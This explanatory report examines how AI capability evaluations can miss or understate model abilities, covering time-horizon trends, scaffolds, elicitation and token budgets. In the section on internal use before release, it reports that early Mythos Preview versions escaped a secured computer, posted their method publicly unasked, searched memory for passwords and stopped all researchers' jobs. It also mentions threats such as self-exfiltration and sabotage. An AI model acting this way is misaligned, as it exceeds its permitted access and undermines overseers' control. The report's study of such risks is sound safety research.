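The 10% figure comes from *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026). METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known, although it often rests on a few attempts or an estimate. Allowing for this uncertainty in various ways changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves much more, by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals more than four months of growth, so a developer could misjudge its current model's ability by as much as it could misjudge the next season's progress. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks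 were more skilled, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

The calculation gives a minimum size for a safety margin. If the threshold is only twice the last measured horizon, models on trend will reach it in 3.6 months, well before the next test on a six-month schedule. The margin also has to allow for jumps, because the trend describes only average growth. If a model as far above trend as Epoch AI's estimate for Mythos Preview arrived just before the next test, a developer that had allowed for six months of ordinary progress would face thirteen months' worth.

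However, abilities grow from one version to the next, not within a finished model, so the time between tests doesn't matter for a developer that tests every new version before anyone uses it. The risk comes from updates to a released model and from versions that staff use internally between full rounds of tests. If a jump is equally likely at any time, it would go undiscovered for an average of three months with tests every six months, and about two weeks with monthly tests.

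### Abilities that the tests do not cover

A safety test run on time can still miss a jump in ability if it measures the wrong task. In CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws in open-source software, the model receives a description of a flaw and has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview scored 83%, against 67% for Opus 4.6, which looks like no more than a good year's improvement. But Anthropic's staff had noticed that Opus 4.6 could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. They made this task into a test, with some of the browser's defences removed, and found that Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably.

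If the company had run only CyberGym, it would have missed the size of the jump, even though it was testing the right model at the right time. It had already begun to move from benchmarks towards attacks on real software, because the benchmarks were becoming too easy for its models. Mythos Preview solved every task it attempted in Cybench, an older set of hacking challenges, in all ten trials of each. Epoch AI says some early claims that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview arose because both models were already close to the highest possible score on several of the benchmarks used to compare them.

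When developers lack suitable tests, they rely on judgement. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not yet dramatically speed up AI research, mainly because its own staff had used the model extensively and did not find it close to replacing them. The company was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Staff also sometimes overestimated the model. In the first weeks, they credited it with several major research contributions that investigation showed to be smaller than they had seemed.

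Anthropic knew to look for all of these abilities. An ability that nobody has thought of is a harder case, and no schedule helps with it.

### Use inside the company before release

Testing before release makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argued that powerful AI is different because a company can endanger the public merely by having it. Once a model is trained, thieves could steal its parameters, even if the company withdraws the model from sale or never sells it. Employees could misuse the model. An AI agent pursuing goals its developer never intended could sabotage research or copy itself to outside machines, possibly while training is still under way.

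METR wants developers to keep their pre-deployment evaluations but also to test earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to forecast abilities before training. It calls for stronger security, monitoring of internal use and more public disclosure. If METR is right, the second step of the argument requires testing before anyone can use the model to cause harm, and for some kinds of harm that means testing before the day of release.

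Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before its limited release. With earlier models, staff could start using a checkpoint as soon as the tests run during training looked satisfactory. The company was worried enough by Mythos Preview's progress to add a 24-hour review before wider internal use. During the review, which the model passed, only a small group had access, and staff ran about a dozen quick assessments. In one, they replayed a week of real internal coding requests. In another, security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own parameters.

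A few dozen significant incidents followed, by Anthropic's count, nearly all of them with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a secured computer and contact the researcher in charge. It got onto the open internet from a machine that was supposed to reach only a few services, and emailed the researcher. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. In other cases, early versions searched a computer's memory for passwords and stopped every researcher's evaluation jobs when one researcher had asked them to stop a single job.

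Many of these are failures of behaviour more than surprises about ability, but the escape depended on an ability that any release decision should take into account. Anthropic admits it was not aware of the level of risk when it first let staff use the model. Its automated audits could not imitate long working sessions on networked computers, which is where the trouble arose. The testing before widespread use was therefore too short and too narrow. The company judged the risk manageable in the end, but called this kind of surprise a concerning precedent. A longer review would have been safer, but Anthropic learned much of what it now knows about the model from internal use, and the review might still have missed some of it.

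### When safeguards are not ready

A developer can run the right test on the right model in time and still have no plan for acting on the result. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. The company decided to withhold the model anyway, largely because of its hacking ability. The decision is reassuring, but it was discretionary, and another developer with the same test results and written policy could have released the model.

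Anthropic was still developing safeguards for future general-release models when it announced Mythos Preview, and limiting access gave it more time. It monitors three categories of cyber request from its partners, from clearly prohibited uses such as writing computer worms to work that is usually legitimate, but does not block any of them automatically. In the future general-release models, it plans to block the prohibited requests and many of the other high-risk ones.

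A poor forecast of a jump in ability matters even when testing works perfectly, because it leaves the developer less time to prepare. Suppose a safeguard takes four months to build and the test takes place two weeks before the planned release. A developer that expected the ability will already have built the safeguard, but one that is surprised must delay the release by three and a half months, restrict access or release the model without proper protection.

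One company's caution also protects everyone else for only a limited time. By June 2026 OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5, which completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result as the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

### Whether the test draws out what is there

The third step is the weakest part of the argument. In AISI's cyber ranges, Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. Anthropic described the outside results on hacking and AI research as lower bounds, and noted that the research tests had been severely short of time. It also disclosed that, late in its own evaluation process, it had found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities.

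McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* and found that newer models usually scored higher when given large token budgets. A test with a fixed, modest budget can therefore understate a new model's ability by more than it understated the old model's. Part of a jump in ability from a larger training run may appear only at budgets the testers never tried.

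A big enough jump will often show up even in a mediocre test. AISI measured its trend with a setup it knew to be restrictive, and Mythos Preview still broke the trend. But developers decide on releases by comparing a score with a threshold, and a test that captures only part of a model's ability can put the score on the wrong side. In the hacking example, the threshold was 30%. If the larger successor can score 35% with good tools, but its testers use a poor scaffold and measure 12%, they will release it with ordinary protections, even though they tested the right version for the right ability before anyone used it. Repeating the test every month wouldn't help, because the same scaffold would keep producing 12%.

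## How much more can better prompts, tools and scaffolding get from the same model?

A better scaffold doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can raise a score only by changing the model's input, acting on its output, or choosing among several outputs. The size of the usual gain, whether two points or thirty, matters a good deal to a developer.

### How the methods work

A language model bases each token on all the preceding text, including its own output. Chain-of-thought prompting uses this by having the model write out intermediate steps. A model that has to answer 17 × 24 with a single number must do the whole multiplication at once. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it only has to add the two results. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate that chain-of-thought prompting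 makes an answer cost up to ten times as much to produce. Few-shot prompts instead add solved examples to the text, which show the model what kind of answer the user wants.

A model only produces text, so it can't use a calculator unless another program reads its output. The model writes a request in an agreed format, the program does the calculation and adds the result to the text, and the model continues. Davidson and colleagues describe Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use five tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. Its translation tool did not significantly improve its translation.

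A scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is software that repeats this exchange. The model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model proposes another, until it submits an answer or runs out of time. The scaffold also controls how errors appear in the text and what is removed when the text gets too long. These details can determine whether the model succeeds.

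*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to move a text box in an image under two different scaffolds. Both times, Kimi started an image editor without an instruction to quit, so the command never finished. One scaffold, PI, sets no time limit on commands, and Kimi was still waiting when the 40-minute deadline passed. The other, openJiuwen, stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified the problem and completed the task in 11 minutes. Its success was partly luck, because the stuck command had already saved the right image, but under PI it had no chance to correct its mistake.

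A scaffold that discards the model's earlier work can hurt performance even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores of its model GPT-5.6 Sol to the official scaffold, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

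OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found a similar effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for a later model at several levels of reasoning effort. At the highest level, the model scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 98.6% with one that preserves its reasoning. At the "low" level, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. ARC Prize reports both scores because the standard scaffold compares all companies' models on equal terms. For a safety test, the higher score is the relevant one, since customers can use the model with its reasoning preserved.

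The last method is to generate several answers and choose one. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is right is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Someone still has to find the right one. Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, and at 5% it often won't be. Another option is a verifier, a copy of the model fine-tuned to estimate whether a solution is correct. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment on mathematics word problems in which a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one. Hackers often don't need a verifier, because they can try each attack and see whether it works.

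### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on a mathematics test may be a bigger or smaller improvement than ten points on a hacking test. To compare methods that help with different tasks, Davidson and colleagues calculate the compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure the same model's score with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach the second score without the enhancement.
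4. Divide. Compute-equivalent gain = C′/C.

On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored higher with few-shot prompting (a few solved examples in the prompt) than the 175-billion-parameter version did with no examples. OpenAI trained both on 300 billion tokens, so training compute was proportional to size, and the larger model used about 26 times as much (175/6.7). The examples therefore improved the small model's score by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. On two other benchmarks, they only lifted the small model above the 13-billion-parameter version, a gain equivalent to about twice the training compute.

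Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They took published results for a range of methods and looked for cases like this one, in which a small enhanced model beat a larger plain one. Four of their estimates show the range of costs:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
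| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | About 10 times |
| Best of 100 answers, chosen by a verifier | Over 26 on mathematics problems | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| LATS, an agent that explores a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |

Most of the methods studied had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Epoch AI's summary gives a typical range of 5 to 30. When a method needed fine-tuning, it usually cost less than 1% of the original training. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because step-by-step reasoning and tool use are standard and a current model's ordinary test score already includes much of the gain.

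The conversion into a single number also has weaknesses, most of which Davidson and colleagues point out. One is that the result depends heavily on how much extra training would have helped. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier agent. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 and took roughly ten times as much compute to train. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, the gain from LATS is 10^(39/15), or about 400. But that slope comes from two models, and if the difference between them had been 20 points, the gain would have been about 90. If extra training did nothing on a benchmark, even a trivial improvement would count as an infinite gain. The same kind of extrapolation, applied to fine-tuning and majority voting on a hard mathematics benchmark, gave a gain of 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues did not believe.

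For many agents the number can't be calculated. A model without a scaffold can't browse the web or run a program, however much compute went into its training, so no value of C′ exists. Where the number exists, it can mislead about breadth, because a calculator improves arithmetic, whereas more training tends to improve nearly everything. Researchers also tend to publish results on benchmarks where their new method does well, and the larger models in the comparisons were sometimes badly trained for their size, which made them easier to beat. A developer can't simply multiply the gains of several methods together either, because a verifier probably adds less to a model that already reasons step by step. The survey is good evidence that cheap methods could once improve performance on particular tasks as much as a much larger training run, but it doesn't show how many points a developer should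 add to a test score.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR took one model, improved the agent around it in stages, and recorded the score at each stage. It wanted to know how large a safety margin developers should leave for improvements made after a test.

The agents attempted 195 tasks in 12 families. Some were practical jobs, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service, or keeping a program running while another program tried to shut it down. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the score. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point scores had levelled off.

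METR began with a simple scaffold that gave the model a command line and Python, and ran it with successive versions of GPT-4. It then kept the June 2023 version and improved the scaffold in three stages. First, it switched to OpenAI's own format for calling tools. Next, it added tools for browsing, editing files, handling images and structured reasoning. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a second version of GPT-4, which METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions, to choose among them.

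| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before OpenAI's post-training, simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training, simple scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| The same post-trained model, METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training added 26 points by METR's unrounded figures, about as much as METR's best agent gained when METR replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR's own work on the agent added only another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently fine-tuned it to work as an agent, but METR still expected substantial room for improvement.

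The gain from 30% to 38% isn't statistically significant, but it could still be large. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points, and 16 points would raise the score by more than half. Developers normally run safety tests after post-training, so this gain is a better guide to what those tests might miss than the earlier 26-point gain, which may have come from revealing an existing ability or creating a new one.

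METR gave reasons why its estimates might be too high. It had chosen tasks on which it expected these agents to perform differently, and it kept some task families only if an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at least once. Choosing tasks this way exaggerates the differences between agents. METR had also spent only a day or two writing prompts for the version without post-training, so the 5% figure probably understates what that version could do and makes the effect of post-training look larger than it was.

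For other reasons, METR's results may understate the gains from elicitation. Few of the tasks were dangerous, and OpenAI had probably put more work into ordinary tasks, so there may have been more easy improvements left to find on dangerous ones. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public interface, without access to the parameters, and it left out some obvious methods, such as fine-tuning on human demonstrations. It also developed its improvements mainly on GPT-4, then applied them to GPT-3.5 Turbo. If they suited GPT-4 better, the gap between the two models looked too large, and the effect of elicitation looked too small by comparison.

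METR also tried two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct (a loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result). Both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. If METR had started from one of them, its improvements would have looked much more impressive.

### Scaffold comparisons from 2026

*Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest claim for scaffolds. It analyses the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which has results for 18 models on a range of agent benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks have both a general-purpose scaffold and a specialised one. The benchmark and the price of the run explained about half of the variation in scores. Also knowing which scaffold was used improved predictions of the score more than also knowing which model was used. In some cases, switching scaffolds gave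 the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price.

This calculation probably understates the importance of models because it adjusts for price. Better models tend to cost more, so the adjustment removes part of the difference between strong and weak models. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the results also depend on the general-purpose scaffold used as the baseline.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of three models with three scaffolds on 100 software bugs. The scaffolds ranged from a bare one that never retried a failed step to one that checked its own work and could go back to an earlier state. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved the score by only 2.5 to 5 points. They calculated that scaffolds produced 7.8 times as much variance as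 models.

But Zhang, Xu and colleagues deliberately picked three models of nearly equal ability, and they limit their claim to comparable models. If they had added a fourth that scored 20 points below their GLM-5.1 with every scaffold, then by their method of calculation, models would have produced more than three times as much variance as scaffolds. Between generations, the model usually matters more than the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that one scaffold's score on the software benchmark SWE-bench rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4.

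Scaffolds made a larger difference on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require an assistant to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered predictions in advance and tested five models with three scaffolds: ReAct, one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater (all the same model), and one that made the model write a full plan before using any tools. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These scores exclude attempts spoiled by a technical fault between the software and Anthropic's service. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap from 28 points to 14. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was only 4 to 6 points.

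Starace expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold, but this did not hold on the harder questions. It is less clear that planning caused Opus's improvement. The ReAct agent had a web browser, while the other two agents had a search tool and a text editor. Both of those agents gave Opus nearly the same advantage over ReAct, so the difference in tools could explain much of it. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have made an outside planner more useful than usual.

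In February 2026, METR tested two commercial products, Claude Code and Codex, and found no advantage over its plain scaffolds. Many people had suspected that these scaffolds understated what models could do, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into their products. METR measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and with ReAct, and that of GPT-5 with Codex and with METR's own Triframe scaffold. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one rated highest.

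METR repeatedly resampled its data to see how far chance could explain the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR then gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. METR said that its versions of Claude Code and Codex were still rough, and that a GPT-5 model trained specially for Codex might have done better with it.

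### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the weaker scaffold lacked. The standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold deleted the model's reasoning, and the weakest one in the experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues had no way to retry a failed step. Fixing a flaw like these can improve results a great deal. METR, by contrast, compared two scaffolds that both worked. Its preliminary measurements also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so METR compared each product with the METR scaffold that seemed to suit the model best.

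A simple scaffold can work well. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on SWE-bench with a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one.

The tasks differ too. An agent that fixes software can do nearly everything through a command line, so extra tools add little. GAIA questions often depend on finding the right web page, so the search tool may matter more than any other part of the scaffold. METR's tasks also have no user, whereas Claude Code and Codex are products for people who check the work as it goes. In METR's tests, GPT-5 with Codex often finished by offering to do more, although no user was present to respond.

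The studies also use different measures. Gundlach and colleagues count a scaffold as better if it reaches the same accuracy for less money. METR gave its agents millions of tokens and measured what they could achieve, so a scaffold that did the same work for a hundredth of the price would have shown no advantage. Cheaper attacks are still a concern, but the lower cost may not change the test score that a developer compares with a capability threshold.

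The measured effect of a scaffold can also depend on whether the best attempt or the average is counted. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares three scaffold settings on 36 long tasks in AI research and development, with three attempts at each. When only the best attempt counted, no model's score varied across scaffolds by more than 0.035 (on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 1). Average scores varied more. Kimi K2.7 Code, for example, gained 0.055 by moving from Claude Code to its own company's scaffold. In that comparison, the scaffold mainly affected how reliably a model did its best work. This would matter more to an office that wants dependable help than to an attacker who can retry until something works.

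The effect of changing the scaffold varies from model to model, even on the same tasks with the same measure. Li and colleagues ran 63 hard command-line tasks with several scaffolds. Claude Opus 5 solved 57% with OpenHands but only 30% with PI, while GPT-6 Astra did better with PI, solving 60% compared with 49% with OpenHands. Each agent had one scored attempt per task, so GPT-6 Astra's difference of seven tasks could be luck, but Claude's difference of 17 is less likely to be. On another benchmark, *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92% with Claude Code and 70% with Codex, while GLM-5.1's scores with four scaffolds differed by at most one point.

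Li and colleagues found part of the explanation in the models' habits. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most of its commands in PI, so it rarely needed the scaffold to set them. Kimi K3 often left out a required part of its instructions when editing files in OpenHands, which ended the run after several identical errors. It avoided this in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing. Some of these habits come from training. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, 2026) found that post-training makes a model's preferences specific to the scaffold it trained with. So a new scaffold can look worse than it is because the model hasn't learned to use it.

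These studies suggest that if a developer already tests with a sound scaffold, switching to a different one will often add between zero and about ten points. METR's 8-point gain in 2024, GPT-5.5's gain of 4 to 6 points and METR's null result in 2026 all fall in that range. Gains of 20 or 30 points occur when the original scaffold lacks something important or suits the model badly. M's rise from 10% to 35% in the hacking example would be one of these larger gains.

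Testers may not know which situation they are in. A scaffold that worked well with last year's model can be a poor match for its successor without crashing or looking broken. To find a model's maximum ability, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, testers who had used only PI would have concluded that GPT-6 Astra was twice as capable as Claude Opus 5, while those who had used only OpenHands would have put Claude ahead.

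## How much does a test's computing budget change what it finds?

Most tests of agents limit the tokens, steps, time or money a model can use on a task. If the model reaches the limit and fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have needed a higher limit. Raising the limit is the simplest form of elicitation, because the model, the prompt and the tools stay the same.

### How an agent spends its tokens

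An agent rereads the record of its work at each step, so long attempts use a lot of computing. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, and everything the model reads or writes counts towards the budget. After 50 steps, the agent has used 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or about 2.5 million tokens. After 100 steps, it has used about 10 million, roughly four times as many. To slow this growth, evaluators use context compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of the record with a summary. Compaction also lets an attempt continue when the full record would be too long for the model to read.

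Testers cap budgets to keep tests affordable and comparable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that these caps used to do little harm. Older models lost track of what they had done and couldn't recover from mistakes, so they soon stopped making progress anyway. In 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that this changed with models released in November 2025, which could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget on hacking tasks.

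A tester can use a large budget for one long attempt or divide it among several short ones. A long attempt lets the agent explore, notice its mistakes and build on earlier work. Short attempts give it fresh starts, which help if its first idea fails, but it can't finish a task that needs more tokens than each attempt allows.

### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any model used to solve it. It covers 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's hacking tasks. Tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time, with a fitted exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person 60 times as long would need between 18 and 60 times as many tokens. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These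 imply a much steeper rise than the exponents do, so both are best read as rough guides.

Suppose a model never fails but uses a million tokens for every hour a person would need. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, it would solve every task up to two and a half hours long and none that was longer. Its measured time horizon would be about two and a half hours, entirely because of the cap. In AISI's tests, no model completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack that would take a person about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

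Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the extra tokens that longer tasks naturally need from extra tokens spent to get a better result on the same task. Raising a token cap can improve scores in both ways, but the difference affects who can afford the ability. If tokens grow only in line with task length, the AI's cost for each hour the task would take a person stays about the same. If each improvement on the same task needs ten times as many tokens, only well-funded users will be able to afford large gains.

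### AISI's results on hacking

AISI and Irregular jointly tested models on part of their private sets of hacking tasks, using much larger token budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles 4.6 times over that range, and each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. The model would look harmless at the smaller budget but would reach the 30% threshold in the hacking benchmark example at the larger one. At that rate, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

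Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens also increased AISI's estimate of the leading models' time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it would double every 2.9 months at the larger one, growing 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold.

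The direction of this result is more certain than its size. When AISI published its trend in May 2026, its longest task took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took 8 hours or more. If the task set was the same, a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in it. AISI had also said that without the 2.5-million-token cap, models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. It kept the cap for that reason and to compare new models with old ones. Without the cap, GPT-5.5 succeeded in every attempt at the one long task it had sometimes failed.

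The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study, in which Lyptus Research measured hacking horizons with the help of ten security professionals. GPT-5.3 Codex also did better with a larger budget in this study. Its horizon at a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million.

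### McFadyen and colleagues' seven benchmarks

To find out whether this happens outside hacking, McFadyen and colleagues tested three generations of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of GPT-5 (5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, with 86 practical tasks at a command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 software engineering tasks
- FrontierMath, with 12 problems in advanced mathematics
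- HealthBench, with 100 difficult medical conversations, which a language model marks against criteria written by doctors
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with 100 expert questions from many subjects

They added existing AISI results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and for five models on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million.

On the five main benchmarks, every model used the same simple ReAct scaffold, which compacted the context once it passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition, it received only confirmation that each answer had been saved. In the other, it received feedback on whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the attempt ended when it succeeded. Each model made five attempts per task in each condition. An attempt counted as solved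 if any of its answers was correct.

The table gives the average gain from raising the budget above the upper end of the range usually published. The last column divides this gain by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets, to adjust for the size of the increase.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
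|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising the budget beyond its usual level would improve scores on both software benchmarks very little. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro but doubtful for TerminalBench, where the budget rose by only 37%. TerminalBench's gain per tenfold increase in budget is close to FrontierMath's, although an estimate from such a small increase is unreliable. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems, each worth 8 points.

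At the largest budget, all six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks and three of five on The Last Ones. The threshold is low, since a model counts as still improving if the last doubling of the budget added about 0.3 points. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. On HLE, most models levelled off only well beyond the usual budget. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

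A curve can stay flat because the model left the extra tokens unused. The researchers ended an attempt when a model gave three or more equivalent answers in a row. This rule ended nearly all the HealthBench attempts, and hardly any ran out of tokens. A different prompt or scaffold might have kept the models trying new answers. On TerminalBench, by contrast, 34% of attempts without feedback ran out of tokens.

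McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten short ones that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On HLE, splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, splitting added only about 3 points, and only when the total budget was near the maximum, because at smaller budgets each short attempt ended too soon.

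HealthBench rose even more, from 50% to 78%, but its marking was unreliable. Compared with two stronger models, the marker scored 17% of answers at least 0.2 too high and 18% at least 0.2 too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out, which is true in an average but not when the best of ten attempts counts. In that case, a mark that is too high can turn a failure into a success, while one that is too low makes no difference if another attempt passes.

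### Why newer models gain more from larger budgets

Extra tokens help only if the agent can still succeed. Suppose an older model has a 20% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake in every million tokens, and a newer one has a 2% chance. After 10 million tokens, 11% of the older model's attempts could still succeed, compared with 82% of the newer model's. After 50 million, almost none of the older model's attempts could, compared with 36% of the newer model's. Raising the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens would therefore help the newer model a lot and the older model hardly at all.

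The results of McFadyen and colleagues are consistent with this. Newer models solved tasks that older ones could not, and succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could solve. These improvements explained most of the progress at large budgets. Newer models also used fewer tokens per solved task on four of six benchmarks, but this contributed less. Once models had begun to solve tasks, newer ones gained more than older ones from each tenfold increase in tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench. On the other three benchmarks, the gain had little relation to a model's release date.

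Fixing a cap on a test's computing budget can cause a large error, which tends to grow as models improve. AISI found that one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours with a larger budget.

Older models sometimes gain more, depending on how testers spend the tokens. Splitting the budget into short attempts helped older models more on all five main benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026) gave agents extra computation or extra information partway through a task. Extra computation raised the weakest model's success rate by about 13 points but did almost nothing for GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the hardest cases, extra information helped all six models. These findings may be compatible with AISI's results, because an agent attacking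 a network spends much of its budget running commands that give it new information.

Averages can also hide declines on individual tasks. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set. A developer can't assume that a new model will pass every test its predecessor passed, even with the same computing budget.

### Where extra tokens stop helping

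When METR (2026) quadrupled the token budget in the test of Claude Code, the time horizon barely changed, which is the clearest exception to AISI's findings. A gain had seemed possible because the score had not clearly levelled off at the original limit of 8 million tokens. AISI cites METR's results as a reason to doubt that the pattern in hacking holds for all software work.

More tokens also don't guarantee a better plan. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents tried to improve other models through post-training. On school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens or so added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks that needed a strategy they hadn't started with, agents spent the extra tokens refining their original approach. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised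 scores on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, but didn't meaningfully raise them on a benchmark of defensive security work.

Researchers have also underestimated how much extra attempts would raise scores. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr describes early results on RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended research engineering tasks. METR's researchers thought the tasks were far too hard for models such as o1-preview and expected scores to level off quickly as they allowed more attempts, but the scores kept rising.

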